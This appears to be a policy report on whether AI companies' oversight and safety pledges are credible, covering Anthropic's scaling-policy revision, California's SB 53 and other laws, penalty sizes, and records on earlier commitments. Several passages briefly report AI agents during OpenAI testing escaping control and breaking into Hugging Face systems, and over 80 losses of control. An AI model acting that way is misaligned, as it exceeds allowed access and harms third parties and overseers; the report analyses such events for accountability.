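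Companies know more than outsiders about which game they are in, but their claims about it are cheap talk, because a company in the second game has an incentive to say it is in the first. Its statements to investors may be more revealing. If it says that the first developer to reach some level of capability will dominate the market, it is describing something close to a payoff of 5. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, believes that some developers not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, at least one company is in the second game, and even companies in the first should expect that company to race.

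### Four tests of a condition

The games suggest four questions to ask about any condition.

Outsiders can't always observe whether a pledge's condition has been met. The passage of a law and the release of a model are public, but what a competitor is training, or using only inside the company, usually isn't. Appendix A's first two conditions depend on this kind of information, which is why Anthropic expects to often be unsure whether they are met. It hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety measures, and says it intends to do so itself. Evaluators inside several companies could also help by confirming what each one is doing.

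If a pledge's condition can be met, an assessor should be able to describe a plausible sequence of events that would make it true. A pause by a handful of named developers is difficult but imaginable, whereas a pause by every company and country is so unlikely that a chief executive can support it without expecting to do anything. The executive may be sincere, but a careless rival could say the same with as little expectation of having to act.

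If a company decides for itself whether the condition in its pledge has been met, it can put off its duty by finding the evidence insufficient. Anthropic judges all three conditions in Appendix A. The shared auditor described in *Coordinated Pausing* would avoid this problem. A company that means its pledge loses little by letting an outsider decide, as long as it trusts the outsider's competence.

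A conditional pledge is more credible if the company works to bring the condition about. The pledge requires almost nothing of the company until the condition holds, but campaigning for the condition takes money and political goodwill now. In March 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic ought by its own logic to push harder for regulation, and that its efforts fell short, though they acknowledged the difficult political climate. Amodei has since published two proposals for legislation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to release a policy framework on the pace of development by that date. These are steps in the right direction, and the January deadline will be easy to check. A harder test will come when legislators are considering a bill and the company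 must decide how much to spend on it.

A pledge that applies only if Anthropic is in the lead is a special case. The company already tries to build the best models, so its effort to take the lead isn't evidence of whether it wants the duty that comes with it. Who declares that Anthropic is in the lead matters more than that effort.

### Honest conditions or a broken promise?

People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about whether version 3.0 made the company more trustworthy. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about it but became more positive. They describe three options for a company that expects to be unable to meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause when it fell short, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise,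 explain why, and offer more transparency instead. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

Karnofsky similarly argues that nobody yet knows enough to write binding commitments that will still make sense years later, and that some of the security standards the old policy implied are not currently achievable. Supporters of the change also say that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from reporting honestly, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause.

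An episode shortly before the change gives supporters some evidence that the old threshold was hard to assess honestly, and gives critics some reason to question the timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed the obligation.

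Mowshowitz agrees with the supporters more than his tone suggests. He is glad Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and he doesn't think it should pause just because it once said it would. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that a commitment its maker can rewrite is only a statement of intent. He would like Anthropic's staff to say "intending" instead of "committed".

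There is good evidence that people relied on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic of the original policy that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says staff used the commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He says they also used them to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider stricter ones.

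The replies from inside the company are mixed. Hubinger says he was describing the policy's limits and never claimed that they would not change. Drake Thomas, another employee, considers version 3.0 an improvement but concedes that the early text and many staff statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He says this was poor judgement that deserves criticism, and that he shares the blame. He also says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. That does not mean the change had been decided by then, and the board approved it only shortly before its release. Even so, in May 2025 the company was still publicly describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy unsafe models.

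Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Version 3.0 is probably a more accurate guide than its predecessors to what Anthropic would do in a race. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any outsider could see whether it would keep it, which is evidence against relying on its promises that would require greater sacrifices. By this report's definition, the 2023 promise was not a credible commitment.

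A pledge can still have some value even if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the policy, and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The criticism it received in 2026 was a real penalty, though one it was evidently willing to accept, and Mowshowitz himself says public anger was the mechanism meant to enforce the policy. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is too early to say how long or how costly that pause will be.

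An assessor can estimate the chance that a company will ever do what it conditionally promised by multiplying three probabilities: that the condition comes true, that the clause is still in place by then, and that the company complies. If the assessor puts these at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the result is about 0.19. The risk that the company will rewrite the clause first is easy to overlook. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, or a revision about every four months, although the three commitments in Appendix A have so far survived intact.

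A company that wanted to raise the middle figure could promise that any change weakening its policy would take effect only after six months and would not apply to models already in training. It could still weaken the policy, but a change made the week before a release would not apply to that release. It could also make more promises that don't depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, and a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would be very burdensome, and a competitor's behaviour would not excuse the company from either.

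## Who can hold the company to its word

A company that can rewrite its own pledge and decide whether the pledge's conditions are met will keep an inconvenient promise only if it wants to or if someone else can penalize it for breaking the promise. State attorneys general, federal regulators, the European Commission, investors, directors, employees and customers might all do so. They differ in which promises they can act on, what they can do about a breach, and how often they act. In the earlier model, these differences determine *p*, the chance that outsiders catch a breach, and *R*, what the company then loses.

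### The same promise in two documents

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. A developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a false statement that the law prohibits.

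A company can make the same promise in two places with different legal results. Suppose it writes in a blog post that it will hold back any model that fails an outside safety test, and then releases a model that failed. California probably has no claim under SB 53 for the broken promise alone. But if the promise is in the framework the company published to comply with SB 53, the Attorney General can ask a court to fine the company.

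SB 53 has some force outside the framework, because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. But a promise doesn't become a false statement just because the company later changes its mind. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments also exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

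OpenAI has two such documents. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and it still has its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

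OpenAI had tested these models under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control, which is the danger OpenAI's agents had demonstrated at Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the Governance Framework explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements. A court might accept that, but a promise to assign tiers to each new model is fairly plain, and anyone can check whether the tiers are there.

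An earlier complaint was harder to judge. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the text, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A law like SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, because vague wording helps a company defend itself when a regulator can fine it for breaking its framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that companies are free to choose the rules they must then follow.

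Anthropic also has a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An assessor should compare a company's two documents to see which promises appear only in the voluntary one. A company may have an innocent reason for leaving a promise out of the legal document, such as wanting to try out a rule before a state can fine it for breaking that rule. But a state may be able to enforce a promise that appears in both, and the company knew this when it wrote the promise down.

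### What SB 53 doesn't cover

SB 53 was of little use after the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The agents broke into computer systems but injured nobody. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, requiring more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

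Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener also wrote SB 53, and he thinks the narrower law was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Late amendments weakened SB 53 further by limiting some types of incident to those that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

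Defenders of SB 53 can fairly say that punishment was never its main purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. That is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which rules will work, although the report adds that California needs stronger evaluators and better information on serious incidents.

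Outsiders will see only part of that evidence. The bill text that the California Legislature considered exempts incident reports, summaries of the risks of internal models and employees' reports from public records requests. The state will begin publishing annual reports on incidents in 2027, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These reports will therefore be of little help in checking whether a particular company kept a particular promise.

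The state could also lose some of its powers, and a promise that only a state can enforce becomes much weaker if Congress takes that power away. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

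### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It resembles SB 53 but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 became the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Larger fines increase *R*, and audits increase *p*. The Illinois law also requires something close to what the signatories of the White House accord promised voluntarily, which gives that part of the accord legal backing.

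The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the provider more than the fine. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how it uses them.

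Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties as the others, and a signatory that ignores the Code hasn't automatically broken the law, since it can show that it complied in another way. But the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine so, unusually for a voluntary pledge, a regulator can use it to judge a company's conduct.

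The Act works best against models that a company sells in Europe. A company could keep a dangerous model for its own researchers, and the Commission would find it harder to enforce the Act against that model.

### Promises as claims to customers

Consumer law covers some promises that never appear in a filed framework. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and kept going despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

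If a court agrees, OpenAI will pay penalties over assurances it gave voluntarily. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, as well as court-ordered monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

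OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he served a subpoena in September and says he received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on either account.

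California's suit against OpenAI is stronger evidence that the state is willing to act because its economy and budget benefit so much from AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI companies had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

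Other enforcers are using similar laws. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. PPC Land reported that much of the case contrasts the company's public statements on safety with what happened to users. At least eight more states have sued over harm to children and dangerous medical advice. These cases are about ChatGPT, not oversight pledges, but the states treat a company's safety assurances as claims that customers relied on.

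At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, an FTC spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands reportedly cover safeguards, incidents, privacy policies and marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

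The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. If the FTC took a similar approach to AI safety claims, a company would risk a large penalty only if it broke an order from an earlier case.

Deception law works much better against false descriptions than against abandoned promises. The claim "We monitor every test" is false if nobody was watching, while the promise "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" is deceptive if the company is already breaking it or never meant it, which is hard to prove. A company that announces it is dropping a promise before breaking it has probably deceived nobody in the legal sense, even if employees and legislators had relied on the promise for years. Anthropic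 openly withdrew its promise to pause, so a deception case over that change is hard to imagine.

### Investors and contracts

Investors can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares, whether the company is listed or is a private one selling shares. American law partly protects companies' forecasts if they come with adequate warnings, but not if they are made in an initial public offering. A company's prospectus is therefore a good place to look for its oversight pledges. If a pledge is missing from the prospectus, or appears only among the risks to the business, the company's lawyers probably didn't want investors to rely on it.

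Shareholders who sue over a false statement can usually recover only the money it cost them. If a company breaks a promise to delay a model and its share price rises, they have nothing to recover. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements about responsibility and integrity, because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on such statements. Securities law is most likely to help when a breach leads to an accident, the accident reduces the share price, and the company had described its safeguards in detail.

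A public pledge is rarely a contract, since nobody gives the company anything in exchange. A customer can make the pledge binding by writing it into a purchase agreement. For example, a large bank could require its AI supplier to have a named auditor test each model, and reserve the right to leave and recover its fees if the supplier doesn't. Most users lack the bargaining power to do this and accept the supplier's standard terms.

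OpenAI made a stronger kind of agreement when it restructured as a for-profit company in 2025. KQED described the restructuring as tied to an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. *Politico* reported that this agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, as relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI got something it wanted in return for its promises, and Bonta can go to court to enforce them. An assessor should give such a pledge much more weight than the same words on a website, though having a committee does not guarantee that it will ever refuse a release.

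### Directors, employees and customers

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that duty, and they gain the most from sales. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board, and its trustees have less of a conflict of interest because they own no shares. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

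OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. A board can probably enforce a pledge only when the employees and major investors would tolerate the result.

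Directors can also have interests of their own. According to ArcaMax, the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI told Bonta that Altman and three colleagues had a conflict of interest because they held shares in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. This is an allegation, but an assessor can check what directors own before relying on them to restrain the company.

Employees are most useful for raising *p*, because they see things outsiders can't. SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping certain staff from disclosing information if they reasonably believe the company endangers public safety or has violated the law. If the company retaliates, these employees can sue, but only for court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). An engineer who loses unvested shares worth millions may not think that is enough. Late amendments to the bill also removed protection for contractors.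 Embedded evaluators probably aren't protected either, because they work for outside organisations, although they may know more about a company's compliance than most of its staff.

By leaving, customers can punish a company faster than anyone else can, but they rarely know whether it kept a pledge about testing or internal models. They are more likely to notice when a rival's product is better.

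### Who may change the pledge

An enforcer can only hold a company to the version of a pledge that is in force. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Suppose a company's framework says it won't release a model that fails a certain test, and a model fails on 8 October. The company removes the rule on 10 October, releases the model the next day, and publishes the amended framework on 9 November. It appears to have followed the law, provided it also published a report on the model's risks when it released the model.

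Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect. Readers therefore learn of a change sooner under the policy, even though the state can't enforce it. Neither arrangement gives outsiders time to object.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to send the Commission their updated frameworks and explain the changes. The Commission can't veto an amendment, but it can ask whether the company still meets its duties under the AI Act, which the company can't change. OpenAI's agreement with Bonta is firmer still if, as with most contracts, neither side can change it alone. Companies can lobby a legislature to amend its own law, but they have to do so in public and persuade other people.

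### What the penalties amount to

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $1,490 a second. The table compares several penalties with that revenue. In the last column, *p* is 0.2, so the company pays a penalty for one breach in five.

| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it | Expected cost at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | 1.7 seconds | $500 |
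| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeated violation | $3 million | 34 minutes | $600,000 |
| SB 53, twelve violations | $12 million | 2 hours 14 minutes | $2.4 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.41 billion | 11 days | $282 million |

The figure of twelve violations assumes that a court hearing the Midas Project's complaint would count each of the four missing tiers separately for each of the three releases. It might well count only three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. The EU figure is also generous, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine equals less than four days of its current revenue.

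In the hypothetical case from the start of this report, releasing the faulty model immediately would spare the company a three-month delay and $3 billion in lost sales. With a detection probability of *p* = 0.2, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion to make the breach unprofitable. At Anthropic's rate, $15 billion is nearly four months of revenue. Even if detection were certain, the maximum EU fine would be less than half of the $3 billion. The expected SB 53 fine of $200,000 is less than the company would lose in sales during nine minutes of delay.

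The Unfair Competition Law could bring large penalties, even though it looks like the weakest of the four laws, because the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, counting a very large number of separate communications at $1,250 each. At $2,500 each, 1.2 million violations would cost $3 billion. A court that counted every misled customer could quickly reach that number for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, but nobody knows whether a court would count that way.

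Court orders may worry a company more than fines. If a judge required OpenAI to prove that its test environments were secure before it resumed testing, the order would impose the delay that the company might have hoped to avoid by breaking its word. A $1 million fine would matter more to a small developer, but SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework.

Some broken promises are much easier to detect than others. Anybody can see that a risk tier is missing, so *p* is close to 1 at that stage, but a skipped internal test is much harder to discover. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED, so for a while even OpenAI couldn't have reported it. Bonta says OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents weren't necessarily broken promises,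 but they suggest how much can go wrong inside a company before outsiders hear of it.

Even when a breach becomes public, the company loses nothing unless somebody acts on it. The Midas Project published its complaint about the missing tiers in September, and there is no public sign that California had imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December. If an assessor gives a breach a 50 per cent chance of coming to light, the Attorney General a 40 per cent chance of then suing, and the suit a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, *p* in the model is only 0.1. The deterrent could grow quickly if Bonta wins his case. For now, a promise in an SB 53 framework seems closer to the corporate emissions targets, for which a *k* of 0.1 to 0.3 seemed reasonable, than to the arrangements for nuclear operators.

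### Is reputation enough?

One could reply that fines hardly matter, because losing the trust of recruits, customers and legislators would cost a company far more than $1 million. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. The company notified affected organisations, published its findings, strengthened its safeguards and delayed its newest model, all without waiting for a court order. A company that cared only about statutory fines would have had little reason to do so much about an incident that SB 53 didn't cover.

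However, OpenAI also faced legal pressure. Bonta said in September that his office had been involved with the incident since the start, and the FTC had been investigating the industry for months. OpenAI could reasonably have expected lawsuits and new legislation if it did nothing, so we can't infer from its response how it would have behaved if only its reputation had been at risk.

Evidence from quieter breaches is less encouraging. The Midas Project's accusation in February attracted national press coverage, yet OpenAI published its legal framework in May and then assigned none of the promised risk tiers in the three major releases that followed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even though doing so drew considerable criticism. The press ignored nearly all the missed emissions targets described earlier. Reputation seems to discipline companies best when a failure is dramatic and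 easy to explain, as when AI agents break into another company's computers. Most oversight pledges concern audits, reports and access to documents, and few customers will hear about it if a company breaks one.

Reputation also restrains a company only if the people it disappoints have a better alternative. Pusateri defended OpenAI by saying that every major lab has the same problem. If he is right, a customer or recruit who leaves OpenAI over its safety record would gain little by switching to a rival, so OpenAI has less to fear from losing their trust.

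## Checking whether earlier pledges were kept

Laws and reputation only sometimes punish an AI company for breaking its word, so an assessor also needs to know whether the company kept its earlier pledges. Memory is a poor guide because critics tend to remember a dramatic reversal and forget the reports that came out on time, while companies tend to mention the pledges they kept and leave out the ones they broke. A complete list of pledges and their outcomes, made by the same rules for every company, takes longer to compile but is much harder to dispute.

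### From a list of pledges to six outcomes

The assessor begins by listing every pledge the company has made, with its exact wording and due date. The search should cover government announcements, old versions of safety frameworks, letters to legislators and executives' social media posts. If a pledge has no due date, the assessor has to choose a reasonable one, such as the company's next major release, and say so.

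The assessor should write down what would count as keeping each pledge before looking for evidence. Someone who has already read a company's safety report can easily set the standard so that the company narrowly passes or narrowly fails. For example, if a company promised to share information with governments, the assessor should decide in advance whether a public blog post is enough.

The assessor next gathers evidence, usually starting with dated documents from the company. Confirmation from whoever was supposed to benefit, such as a government agency or an auditor, is stronger evidence, and accounts from employees can fill gaps. It is wise to save copies, because companies take documents down, and to ask the company about anything missing before recording a failure. The assessor can then give each pledge one of six outcomes.

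| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised by the due date | Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2023 to share information with governments, and later gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release |
| Partly kept | The company did some of it, or did it late | OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, but limited which employees they could talk to |
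| Broken | The due date passed and the company hadn't done it | Any company that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and published nothing |
| Rewritten before it fell due | The company weakened or withdrew the pledge first | Anthropic's promise to pause |
| Not yet tested | The due date or the condition hasn't arrived | The White House accord's external auditor, due by the end of 2026 |
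| Cannot be known | The evidence isn't public | Whether most signatories of the 2023 commitments have a programme to detect insider threats |

Rewriting needs its own row because, as the dispute over Anthropic's policy showed, it is neither a breach nor a success.

Some ratings are provisional. OpenAI called its evaluator programme a first phase, so a rating of "partly kept" could become "kept" if later phases give the evaluators wider access.

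### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2023 White House commitments are the best-documented set of AI pledges. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

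The scores were based only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, since each company controls its own score. But a company can also raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else.

On average the companies earned 53 per cent of the marks. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The study covers five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, but not xAI, which did not sign in 2023.

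The averages for each commitment vary far more than one would expect if companies had simply worked through the list.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI tested for all the listed risks |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | All sixteen joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
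| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Anthropic alone mentioned an insider risk programme |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Every company reported what its model could do |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
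| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, though they also have the best excuse for saying little about that protection. Weights are the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress and found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing.

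Some companies got marks for promises that didn't apply to them. The eight companies that make no audio or image models each got all four marks for labelling such content, a total of 32. Palantir got another three for protecting weights because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Without these 35 marks, the average falls from 53 to 50 per cent. Anthropic drops from 80 to 77 per cent, level with Google, while OpenAI's score stays the same. An assessor comparing companies should leave out of each company's score any promises that don't apply to it.

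### Two checks on the figures

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier, corrects for agreement by chance. Their separate rates of saying yes aren't in the study, but if each said yes 53 per cent of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50 per cent, of the scores. Kappa is then

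(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

On a scale that researchers often use, this level of agreement is moderate, and "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61. The scorers disagreed on 117 scores, about seven per company, and a different team might have settled many of them differently. The one-indicator gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore too small to show a difference between them, but no reasonable rescoring would close the 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple.

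Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments are vague about matters such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as they scored, which is not ideal because a scorer may unconsciously fit the criteria to the evidence. But they published a justification for every score, so anyone who disagrees can redo the scoring.

A second check concerns model weights, for which Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Each of the sixteen companies could earn three marks, one per indicator, for a total of 48. They write that eleven companies got zero and none got full marks, so the other five could have earned at most two marks each, or 10 of 48 (20.8 per cent). If that description is right, the average can't be 22.9 per cent, but it could be 17 per cent (8 marks).

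The difference comes from Palantir's three free marks. Wang and colleagues include them in the score tables, but in the text they count Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. The lower figure better reflects how much companies disclosed about protecting weights. The choice hardly changes the overall average (53.3 or 52.7 per cent). The abstract of the conference version gives 54 per cent.

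### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The list of signatories overlaps with the White House list but also includes xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, summarises the full text as three outcomes that companies "are expected to realize", but in practice the safety framework got most of the attention.

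The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, graded the results that month. Its best grade was a B-, and six companies got an F. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a copy of the group's press release, names Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among the majority that had not met every part of the promise. Meta had published a framework by then, so the group was grading the content of the frameworks as well as whether they were on time. Under the six outcomes, a company that published a thin framework on time partly kept its promise, and only a company that published none broke it. The grades also reflect one organisation's opinion of what a good framework contains.

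Compliance has since improved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks later in 2025. xAI had released only a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May but published the document in August. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have such a framework, so having one in 2026 is weak evidence that a company keeps voluntary promises.

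The signatories also made a harder promise in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. No company has publicly abandoned a model on those grounds, and outsiders can't tell whether any should have, so for most signatories the promise is either untested or impossible to check. Anthropic has withdrawn its own promise to pause, which makes the Seoul promise harder to rely on.

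### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge concerned safety research rather than outside oversight, but it is a useful case because keeping it meant giving up compute, the scarce processing power that AI developers compete for.

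Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders resigned. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, had written publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

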